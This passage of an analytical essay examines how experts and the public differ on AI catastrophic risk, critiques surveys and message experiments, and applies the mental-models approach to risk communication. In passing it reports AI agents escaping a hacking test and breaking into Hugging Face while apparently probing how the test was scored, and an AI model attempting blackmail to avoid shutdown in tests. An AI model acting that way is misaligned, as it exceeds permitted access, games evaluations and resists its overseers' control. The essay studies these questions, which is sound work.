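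None of these definitions requires having studied how machines might come to do harm. An expert in face recognition may never have thought about instrumental convergence. Limiting the group to AI safety researchers would create the opposite problem, because many of them entered the field after finding the argument convincing. A survey of safety researchers would therefore show a large gap with the public, while a survey of engineers might show a much smaller one.

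The make-up of the group can affect the result even within a single survey. In Pew's sample, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the same percentages would have produced an overall figure of about 50%.

Most people invited to these surveys also didn't reply. Dreksler and colleagues had answers from 6.2% of the researchers who received their email, and Gates described a very low response rate, with friendly people more likely to reply. Both kept AI safety out of their invitations, which should have reduced any bias towards people worried about it. But if 30% of all researchers were worried, and they were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 46% of the replies (0.30 × 2 ÷ (0.30 × 2 + 0.70)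 = 0.46). Pew did not weight its expert sample, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts, and it says the results represent only the people who responded.

Some experts also earn their living from AI. In the Pew survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Employees may play down the risks because they profit from the technology, but people who distrust the companies may also avoid working for them. The survey can't separate these explanations. Safety researchers have a financial interest too, since their funding depends on others taking the danger seriously.

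A gap between AI experts and the public doesn't show that the public is wrong. Communications of the ACM reports a University College London survey in which AI researchers tended to assume that the public distrusts AI because it knows too little. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disagreed, saying that people have nuanced views that don't depend on technical details. Field likewise attributes sceptical experts' disagreement to ignorance. Ignorance may well be part of the reason in both cases, but people can also understand an argument and reject it, as many of the interviewed researchers did.

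### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Experts answered all of these surveys before OpenAI's agents escaped their test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. If that is right, a real attack on people who had nothing to do with the test did not require hatred, ambition or a felt will to survive.

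This counts against the idea that a machine must be hostile to do anything seriously wrong. It is weaker evidence against the harmless-by-default belief, which concerns serious harm to people, because a computer break-in is far less serious than deaths or extinction. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so attacking computers was close to their assigned task, and an agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. Someone like LeCun could fairly describe the episode as a failure of safeguards, while Russell could reply that the safeguards were necessary only because a machine with no ill will had a reason to get past them.

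## Experiments that try to change people's beliefs

If someone fears AI only because they think it has a special motive, persuading them that it has none should remove the fear. Explaining how a machine could do harm without such a motive should worry people who hadn't considered it. Researchers could learn a lot about the harmless-by-default belief by giving people either message and then measuring their views.

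### Telling people that AI is not conscious

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a FrameWorks Institute guide for campaigners, recommends a message similar to the first one, describing AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In the institute's 2020 interviews, people had blamed harm from AI on bad actors, and the institute wanted to draw their attention to biased data and the companies behind AI instead.

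In a methods supplement, the FrameWorks Institute says that 8,255 Americans took part in the tests between December 2022 and August 2024. It used three main methods:

- **Interviews.** Researchers interviewed 50 people over Zoom in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024. They asked open-ended questions about AI, showed people a message, and asked more questions to see whether it had changed their thinking.
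- **Focus groups.** In August 2023, 36 people in groups of six discussed messages for two hours.
- **Survey experiments.** In three waves, 7,867 adults answered questions about AI. Random groups first read a short message, which stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing.

A pilot survey of 250 people makes up nearly all of the rest. (The figures add up to 8,253, and the supplement also dates the first survey experiment to July 2022, so neither the total nor the dates quite match.)

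Some people in the interviews and focus groups argued at first that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The FrameWorks Institute reports that being told AI isn't conscious left them "seemingly reassured", which suggests that their fear depended on AI having a special motive. That statement doesn't cover off switches, laws or safety tests, so anyone it calmed had probably assumed that a machine would need a mind, and perhaps wishes of its own, before it tried to take over. Someone who feared a machine like Omohundro's chess robot would have no reason to feel safer, because that robot was never conscious.

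However, this evidence is weak. It is qualitative, and the institute doesn't report how many people had feared a takeover or how many of them changed their minds. At most 86 people were involved, because the first 50 interviews tested only metaphors, such as AI as an amplifier, and none mentioned consciousness. The study also had no control group, and people may have wanted to seem receptive to what a researcher had just shown them.

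The message did more than deny that AI is conscious. "A computer process" that finds patterns sounds less capable than a machine that thinks for itself, so the message could have reassured people because they doubted that such a thing could take over. In the 2024 interviews, every version also said that powerful people control AI or that people design and build it. The institute's own explanation is that people came to see AI as something humans can control. If so, they may have been reassured by trust in human control, which is different from believing that a capable machine would be harmless without a special motive.

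People may have seemed reassured partly because the subject had changed. In the focus groups, examples of biased AI in policing, child welfare and health care also moved the conversation away from existential threats, though they were not about consciousness.

Even real reassurance would not prove that someone held the belief. Imagine a person who gives a 50% chance that a machine will have a special motive, a 60% chance of serious harm if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is

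0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 40%

If a researcher convinces this person that the machine has no special motive, the person's estimate of the chance of harm falls to 20%. The person would sound reassured in an interview, but only a fall to about zero would show that they thought a machine without a special motive was harmless.

### What the FrameWorks surveys measured

The surveys in the FrameWorks Institute's supplement don't settle the question, because none included a question about a takeover. In the pilot, people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions, and rated the statements again. Afterward, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed, and this share was highest among those who read the definition that denied AI is conscious. That definition also made people less likely to describe AI as sentient or conscious. These results show that some people accepted the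 message, but not that they found AI less dangerous as a result.

The first survey experiment came closer to a real test. It included three pairs of nearly identical messages, with one message in each pair adding that AI lacks awareness or consciousness. Each of the six message groups and the control group had roughly 220 people. Comparing the messages in each pair would have shown the effect of the sentence about consciousness alone. But the questions afterwards were about bias, regulation and misconceptions such as "AI can develop a consciousness", and the institute has not published these comparisons.

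The closest published figures come from the third experiment. Two messages described the people who choose data, design programs and check results, and both also said that AI isn't conscious. Their readers scored 4.4% and 6.2% lower than the control group on the belief that AI doesn't need humans, though apparently only one of these differences was statistically significant. This is a small change in how independent people think AI is, and it doesn't show whether they became less afraid of it.

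In the Corion experiments, describing one imaginary assistant as having no feelings did not detectably reassure people once they knew whether it could act for itself. But a message about all AI could have a larger effect.

The institute took a side on the fears it was testing. Its guide presents the idea that AI poses an existential threat as a misconception to correct, although experts disagree about whether the threat is real. Whether people should try to reassure others in this way is a separate question.

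### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's views changed.

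About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. About half of them worked outside academia and another 15% were retired. Only four were undergraduates. The surveys asked for:

- the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded;
- how confident people were in that answer;
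- whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction.

People chose their probability from seven bands. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band before the event to the 60–80% band afterwards. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher band after the event, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. Agreement with the statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. People also became slightly more confident.

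The second survey asked how much people had heard or read about the subject before that day. Those who knew less moved more:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

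(The remaining person had heard nothing about it.) The four groups had given similar estimates before the talk, so a high starting point doesn't explain why the experts didn't move up. But the 20% of experts who moved down were only two people.

We might expect this pattern if newcomers heard a convincing argument for the first time, but everyone heard the same talk and there was no control group, so other explanations are possible. People may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about extinction, because the rest of the audience seemed worried, or because they felt they were supposed to. The familiarity ratings are also less reliable than they seem, because someone whose mind the talk had just changed might decide that they hadn't known much about the subject before.

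A simple improvement would have been to ask a random half of the audience for their estimates before the talk and the other half afterwards, so that no one would have an earlier answer to remember. Separating the effect of the argument from that of the atmosphere would also have required a control group that heard a different talk.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to attend an event with such a title are not typical. The attendees' median starting estimate was about 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, though that question didn't ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded. The speaker and the moderator also reported the results themselves.

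A bigger problem for measuring the harmless-by-default belief is that the survey asked only for an overall estimate. Suppose the talk convinced respondents A and C, who both thought that a machine without a special motive was completely safe, that such a machine has a 4% chance of doing serious harm. Their overall estimates would become

A: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 8.6%, up from 5%

C: 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 40.8%, up from 40%

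Both have given up the belief, but A's new answer is in the same 5–20% band as before and C's has hardly changed. The opposite mistake is also possible, because someone who came away thinking that AI is more likely to become hostile would greatly raise their estimate while still believing that non-hostile machines are harmless.

### Humanlike language and a packet of warnings

Critics often complain that words such as "thinks" and "wants" mislead the public about AI. If people believe that a machine needs a motive to be dangerous, such words might also make AI sound more threatening. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether humanlike language changes people's views of AI, including whether they think humans might lose control of it.

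They recruited Americans with no computer science background through Prolific and analysed answers from 815 people who passed a reading test. Of these, 718 were randomly assigned to four groups that read seven or eight pages of fairly neutral articles about either language models or the recommendation systems used by companies such as Amazon and Netflix. For each topic, one version used humanlike language and the other avoided it. For example, one article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

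The humanlike wording made little or no difference. For loss of control, combining the articles on both subjects gave a Bayes factor of 7.14 in favour of no effect. The answers were therefore about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. Results for most of the other 12 outcomes also favoured no effect, and none gave clear evidence of an effect. For the articles about language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

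This result is evidence against the idea that a few humanlike verbs are enough to make people fear AI. It is much weaker evidence about beliefs about special motives, because saying that a machine "thinks" or "answers" doesn't imply that it hates people. The edited articles were also meant to be neutral, and people who know chatbots well may not take such verbs literally.

A fifth group of 97 people read a packet that Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday". The packet came close to explaining how AI could cause harm without malice. One passage described instrumental convergence in plain words, saying that AIs might seek power "as a means to an end", because power and resources would help them accomplish their objectives and being shut down would hinder them. Another article described tests in which the AI model Claude, running a fictional company's email, tried to blackmail an executive who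 planned to shut it down.

After reading this packet, people saw AI's effect on society as clearly more negative. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, but the way the researchers measured it makes this hard to interpret. They avoided repeating questions by asking people to rate three statements before reading and three different ones afterwards. The first three were fairly easy to accept, such as "AI systems are able to influence people's opinions and decisions". The later ones included the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the second set was more extreme:

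| What people read | Average agreement before | Average agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike wording | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| "Doomsday" packet | 3.21 | 3.07 |

Hou and colleagues tested only whether the "Doomsday" group's average had changed, not whether it had changed less than the other groups' averages. Comparing the five groups is more informative, since they all answered the same questions. People who read the warnings ended up about 0.6 points higher than those who read about recommendation systems, a gap that is probably too large to be due to chance. They ended up only about 0.2 points higher than those who read about language models, which might be due to chance. The warnings may well have made people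 more worried about losing control, but part of the larger gap could also be because people who had just read about Netflix pictured something harmless when a question mentioned "AI systems".

The statements about control told people to consider only the AI's behaviour, not the intentions of its makers or users. This usefully excludes human malice, but people could still imagine a machine that hates them or wants power for its own sake. The packet also covered killer robots, false information and "bad actors", so even a clear increase in worry would not show that the passage about power had caused it.

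Warnings like these may encourage people to imagine a humanlike machine. After reading, people in the "Doomsday" group used more humanlike language to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation than they had before. The paper calls this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor of 2.7 is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

### Tests of extinction messages

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best-known experiments on extinction warnings for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments were designed to test whether such warnings make people care less about the problems AI already causes, not whether people think capable machines would be harmless without a special motive. In a post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes gave the sample size as 10,800. She said people consistently prioritized current threats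 such as bias, misinformation and job loss. According to the University of Zurich, people remained aware of these threats even after seeing apocalyptic warnings.

That is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, but it provides little evidence about what people think would make a machine dangerous. Someone may worry more about bias than extinction because they assume that only a hostile machine would kill everyone, or because bias is already happening.

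Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction fail to get the public to act partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the subject relates to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more readily when the topic is jobs, relationships or mental health. The harmless-by-default belief could be another reason extinction warnings fail, since a reader who assumes that extinction would require a hostile machine may dismiss them as science fiction. The study's comparison of topics can't test this, because losing a job to AI differs from extinction in many ways besides motive.

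Field's reading test with AI experts had a more suitable design, because one of its texts was Russell's argument about giving machines the right goals. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading, including "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The survey was meant to take less than 15 minutes, so people could easily have remembered their first answers and repeated them.

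Clearer Thinking's story of the money-making superintelligence was also an argument about harm without malice, but its separate effect remains unpublished.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to explain harm without malice to a random group and then ask what people expect from a machine with no hostile motive. The main studies each lack part of what such an experiment would need:

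| Study | Comparison group | What it measured | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrameWorks Institute, interviews and focus groups | None | How people talked about AI | During the session |
| FrameWorks Institute, survey experiments | A random group that read nothing | Views on bias, regulation and how AI works | Straight after reading |
| Kestin and Soares | None | Overall chance of extinction or loss of power | Straight after the event |
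| Hou and colleagues | Random groups that read other texts | Loss of control and 12 other outcomes | Straight after reading |
| Field | A random group that read a baseline article | Nine statements, including whether AIs will have goals | Straight after reading |

None of these studies shows how long an effect lasts. Someone who has just read about a machine that resists being switched off may repeat the idea ten minutes later but forget it by the following week. The closest thing to a long-term result is the follow-up to Gates's interviews with AI researchers, but those interviews had no control group either, and people can misjudge what changed their minds.

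A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups. One would read Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot, another would read about a machine that hates people, and the third would read something unrelated to danger. Everyone would then estimate the chance of serious harm from a capable machine with no hostile reason, and answer again a month later. If the argument works, the coffee group should give higher estimates than both of the others. If the group that read about hatred gives equally high estimates, the cause is more likely to be general alarm. Even if the argument persuaded nobody, the third group's answers would show what people believe before hearing it.

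## How the gap should shape risk communication

Anyone explaining the risks of AI needs to know whether experts and the public differ in level, mechanism or confidence, because a message that addresses one difference may not address the others. Researchers who study older hazards have a standard method for identifying these differences.

### The mental-models approach

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2002), in *Risk Communication*, describe a way of writing about hazards that starts from how people already think the hazard works. The other two writers are Cynthia Atman and Ann Bostrom, a risk researcher who should not be confused with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They wanted to help people make informed decisions, whether or not the information made them more worried. Their method has five steps:

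1. Summarise what experts know in an influence diagram, which shows the relevant factors and joins them with arrows. An arrow means that knowing one factor should change your prediction of another.
2. Interview members of the audience with open-ended questions, to learn what they believe and what words they use.
3. Survey a larger group to find out how common each belief is.
4. Write a message about the gaps and mistakes that affect people's decisions.
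5. Test the message on its intended readers, revise it, and test it again.

According to the chapter *Our Mental Models Approach*, a message should concentrate on what people need to know but don't already know. This excludes most true facts about a hazard, because people either know them already or can't use them to decide what to do.

Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows why the interviews matter. Householders can fix a radon problem quite easily, but in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023), Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recall that people thought of radon as a lasting contaminant, like the chemicals at a toxic waste site. Someone who thinks a house is contaminated for good has little reason to test it, so a leaflet that only explained how dangerous radon is could have frightened people without getting them to act.

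*Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compared three radon leaflets. People solved problems, thought aloud as they read, and answered true-or-false questions that let them say they were unsure.

*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in 2014, found more than 100 papers that used the approach but only 12 that tested a message developed with it. All 12 reported some benefit, usually better knowledge, but only five reported assigning people to messages at random. The researchers also often wrote both the message and the questions about it, which gave their own message an advantage.

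Other results can matter more than better knowledge. One of the 12 studies tested a video for young women about sexually transmitted diseases. It taught them no more than a book or a brochure did, but six months later the women in the comparison groups were twice as likely to have had a diagnosed infection. Another study corrected a single mistake, about how magnetic fields weaken with distance. A message about the harmless-by-default belief would be similarly narrow. But the magnetic field study measured only knowledge, so it can't show whether the correction changed how people felt about the fields.

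### Applying the approach to the belief

The expert model is the hardest part to produce for AI. Its factors would include the task people give a machine, the machine's abilities, any hostile motive, how well people supervise it, whether it resists interruption, and serious harm. Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell could probably agree on most of the arrows between these factors. LeCun accepted the mathematics of the coffee-fetching robot, so both might draw an arrow from the task to resisting interruption. They would disagree about how strong that influence is and how reliably supervision would counteract it. One diagram with two sets of probabilities could therefore represent both views and show readers where they differ.

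The FrameWorks Institute's 25 interviews can partly substitute for the lay interviews, although they were mostly about predictive algorithms. The survey doesn't exist yet, but the model questionnaire could be a starting point.

Before writing a message, a communicator would also have to show that the belief affects decisions, which it plausibly does. For example, a hospital manager might be deciding whether to let an AI system run the water pumps unsupervised at night. A manager who thinks only malice makes a machine dangerous will check the passwords and the supplier's reputation. One who thinks a machine could do harm while pursuing its task will also want to see how it behaves when somebody interrupts it. Voters face a similar choice between punishing misuse and requiring tests. The FrameWorks Institute argues that people who blame "bad actors" concentrate on controlling individuals and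 underestimate the need to regulate the industry. The institute was writing about bias, but its reasoning also applies to accidents.

Some people have already asked for the part of the expert model they are missing. One person who disagreed with the statement on extinction told Rethink Priorities that they didn't understand why a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". Russell and LeCun would give different answers, but either would help this person more than another percentage.

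### What reassurance would do to A and B

Telling people that machines are not conscious should affect respondents A and B differently, although both put the chance of serious harm at 5%. A gives a 10% chance of a special motive. Suppose that 6 of those 10 points are for a machine that hates people or wants to rule them, and the other 4 are for a malicious person. If A believes the message and concludes that the machine can't hate anyone, only the 4 points remain:

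A: 0.04 × 0.50 + 0.96 × 0 = 2%

B: 0 + 1 × 0.05 = 5%

A is now less than half as worried as before and still has criminals in mind, while B has no reason to change.

Now suppose the message also explains how a machine could do serious harm while carrying out an ordinary task, and A comes to share B's estimate of that risk:

A: 0.04 × 0.50 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 6.8%

A ends up slightly more worried than at the start, but A's reasons have changed far more. About 70% of the risk A sees (4.8 of the 6.8 points) now comes from machines with no special motive, whereas none of it did before. A would now see the point of testing a machine even if its owner was honest. The experts dispute whether A's new estimate is more accurate.

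### The dispute over reassurance

Some communicators would prefer the version that stops after the reassurance. The FrameWorks Institute recommends it, arguing that people who picture AI as an outside force taking over society overlook the people who design and use it. The Institute says that once "existential fears" are in the background, the public can discuss biased data and what to do about it.

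Others make the same recommendation for political reasons. A 2023 editorial in Nature called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) criticises the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said that such fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although its committee accepted that catastrophic risks "cannot be ruled out". An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but are no evidence that superintelligence is the greatest risk.

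Telling people that AI isn't conscious makes a takeover seem less likely only if they assume that an unconscious machine wouldn't attempt one. The message doesn't state this assumption, so readers have no opportunity to question it and may come away more sure of it. If Russell is right, the assumption is false. LeCun's case for optimism doesn't depend on it, because he relies on the absence of evolved drives and on engineers adding safeguards. People's fears could also return if a company persuaded them that its chatbot was conscious, even though the chatbot had become no more dangerous.

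FrameWorks could reply that many people fear takeover for a bad reason, because they think today's AI has a mind of its own, and that removing that reason is not deceptive. That is fair, and a communicator can say that a chatbot probably doesn't resent anyone. But FrameWorks also treats the existential threat itself as a misconception, and no fact about consciousness can show that it is one. The institute does warn about a different side effect, that people who are told AI lacks human awareness may conclude it is objective and free of error, so it recommends also explaining how people and data introduce bias.

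Nobody appears to have published the objection about the hidden premise in response to FrameWorks. Price argues more generally that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights is only a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone.

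By that standard, a communicator would need extraordinary confidence to tell the public not to think about takeover. Critics can reply that hardly any new technology could meet that standard, and that anyone could demand attention by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts the general worry but says it doesn't apply here, because the probabilities AI researchers give are far from tiny. His argument against dismissing the risk is strong, but it gives less guidance on how much of a short conversation to spend on the risk, and he wants people to work on present and future harms together.

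### Whether the two concerns compete

If fear of takeover made people care less about present harms, that would be a practical reason to reassure them, even if the reassurance were logically flawed. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. Randomly assigned groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in style.

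The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. Those ratings should have fallen if concern were a fixed quantity.

The one sign of competition came in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (p = .051), and the drop did not appear in the larger third experiment.

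But the critics mostly worry that the two risks compete for politicians' and journalists' attention. A person can rate both 8 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a newspaper has one front page. Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought, so their results don't show whether talk of extinction takes up politicians' time. In FrameWorks' focus groups, examples of bias moved the conversation away from existential threats, which suggests that subjects do compete for time in a discussion. The two findings are compatible, because someone can stop talking about a danger without becoming less worried about it.

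### When disagreement is not ignorance

Careless use of the mental-models approach could lead communicators to treat every difference between experts and the public as the public's mistake. Scholars call this the deficit model, the idea that people disagree with scientists because they lack knowledge. *Key topics in pandemic health risk communication* describes how, in the early 1980s, communication experts and policymakers regarded lay views as fallible and tried to align them with expert views. Most specialists now recommend two-way communication.

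The sociologist Brian Wynne made the best-known case against the deficit model by studying sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. When fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills in 1986, government scientists expected the contamination to clear within weeks, but it lasted for years. The scientists had relied on findings about a different type of soil and paid little attention to what the farmers knew about their land and animals. Wynne argued that the farmers' distrust of official advice, which an outsider could have mistaken for ignorance of radiation, was a sensible judgment of institutions that had been too sure of themselves.

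People who talk about "bad actors" when a researcher asks about AI may be making a similar judgement. They may care less about how a machine could go wrong than about who owns it and whether that company deserves trust. A researcher who marks them down for not mentioning instrumental convergence would miss this. Someone who says that climate change matters more than AI may have different priorities, which explaining a mechanism would not change.

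Proponents of the mental-models approach reply that their interviews are meant to correct the experts too. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff also reject the deficit model and say that scientists have often failed to understand the public. In Kenya, farmers refused to dip poultry carcasses in a disinfectant that would have reduced food poisoning. The experts learned from interviews that shoppers didn't want to buy the treated meat because they were afraid of the chemicals. In such cases, the researchers add the new factor to the expert model. But householders who believed that radon had left their homes beyond repair were wrong, and experts could correct that mistake while still respecting them.

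This answers only part of Wynne's criticism, since experts still draw the diagram that everyone else's beliefs are compared with. According to the review of the approach, its users assume that the expert model is technically more accurate than the public's. For AI, that assumption is sound for some beliefs but not for others. The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is wrong, and a communicator can say so. The belief that a capable machine without hostile motives would never kill anyone also looks weak, since even some of FrameWorks' interviewees could imagine a fatal glitch. But specialists disagree about whether such a machine might cause a catastrophe. On that question, a communicator can present an argument people may not have heard, but can't mark their answers right or wrong.

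Rethink Priorities suggests that spreading the standard replies to objections, including the objection that AI has no emotions, might increase support for AI safety. That is a reasonable goal for a campaign, but risk communication in Morgan and Fischhoff's sense is supposed to inform a decision without steering it. Rethink Priorities comes close to overlooking this difference. It also suggests finding out whether people have already come across these arguments and whether hearing them has any effect, which is more useful here.

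### What to say when experts disagree

Communicators often have to speak before experts agree. *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information* notes that health authorities had to do so during the COVID-19 pandemic. With AI, communicators could say nothing about the disputed risk, report the range of expert opinion, or explain what the experts disagree about.

It is sometimes right to leave out the risk of extinction, as in a leaflet about biased policing software. Silence is harder to defend when people are already asking whether AI will turn on them, because, as Kara Morgan and Fischhoff warn, confusion and misinformation can take hold when experts say nothing. They also point out that people may feel betrayed when they discover a vaccine risk that scientists hadn't mentioned, even if the benefits are much greater. Someone who had heard only that AI isn't conscious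 might feel betrayed too on learning how many researchers take catastrophe seriously.

Reporting only the range of expert estimates is honest but not very helpful. If one computer scientist says 99% and another says nearly zero, a reader learns only that experts disagree. Saying how many experts hold each view is better, as long as the communicator also says which experts they were. Even then, one reader could take a figure of 10% as the chance that machines will come to hate us, and another could take it as the chance of a terrible accident.

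Explaining the mechanism deals with that problem and gives people something they can apply to new events. It also has a cost. A detailed story about how a disaster might happen can make the disaster seem more likely than it is, so the explanation should include the reasons for doubt. The following draft is an illustration, and nobody has tested it:

> Today's AI systems probably don't hate anyone. Experts disagree about whether that makes future systems safe. Some think a very capable system could do serious harm just by pursuing its task, because people might get in its way or try to switch it off. Others think that engineers will notice such problems early and fix them, or that a system that capable would also learn the limits of its task. People could also use these systems to hurt others.

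In a think-aloud test, readers might well take "get in its way" to mean that the machine resents them. The draft would then reinforce the idea it was meant to question. Readers might also remember only the last sentence, about criminals, because that part is the most familiar.

For most audiences, the best order is probably to explain the mechanism and the objections to it, and then give the range of estimates, since the numbers mean little until people know what they are estimates of. A communicator who has measured the gaps can be more selective:

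| Gap | What it might look like | Message it calls for | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Someone expects much more or much less harm than most experts do | The spread of expert estimates, who gave them and what harm they cover, after checking that the gap isn't really about causes or priorities | A single number presented as the expert view |
| Mechanism, where experts agree | Someone thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database | A plain correction and a short account of how the system works | Implying that the correction settles whether AI is dangerous |
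| Mechanism, where experts disagree | Someone thinks that only a hostile machine or user could cause a catastrophe | How a machine might do harm while pursuing its task, with the main reasons for doubting it | "It isn't conscious" as a reason to feel safe |
| Confidence | Someone is certain that AI will, or won't, turn on us, or is too unsure to form a view | What experts agree on, what they dispute and what evidence could change their minds | Sounding surer than the evidence allows in order to calm or alarm people |
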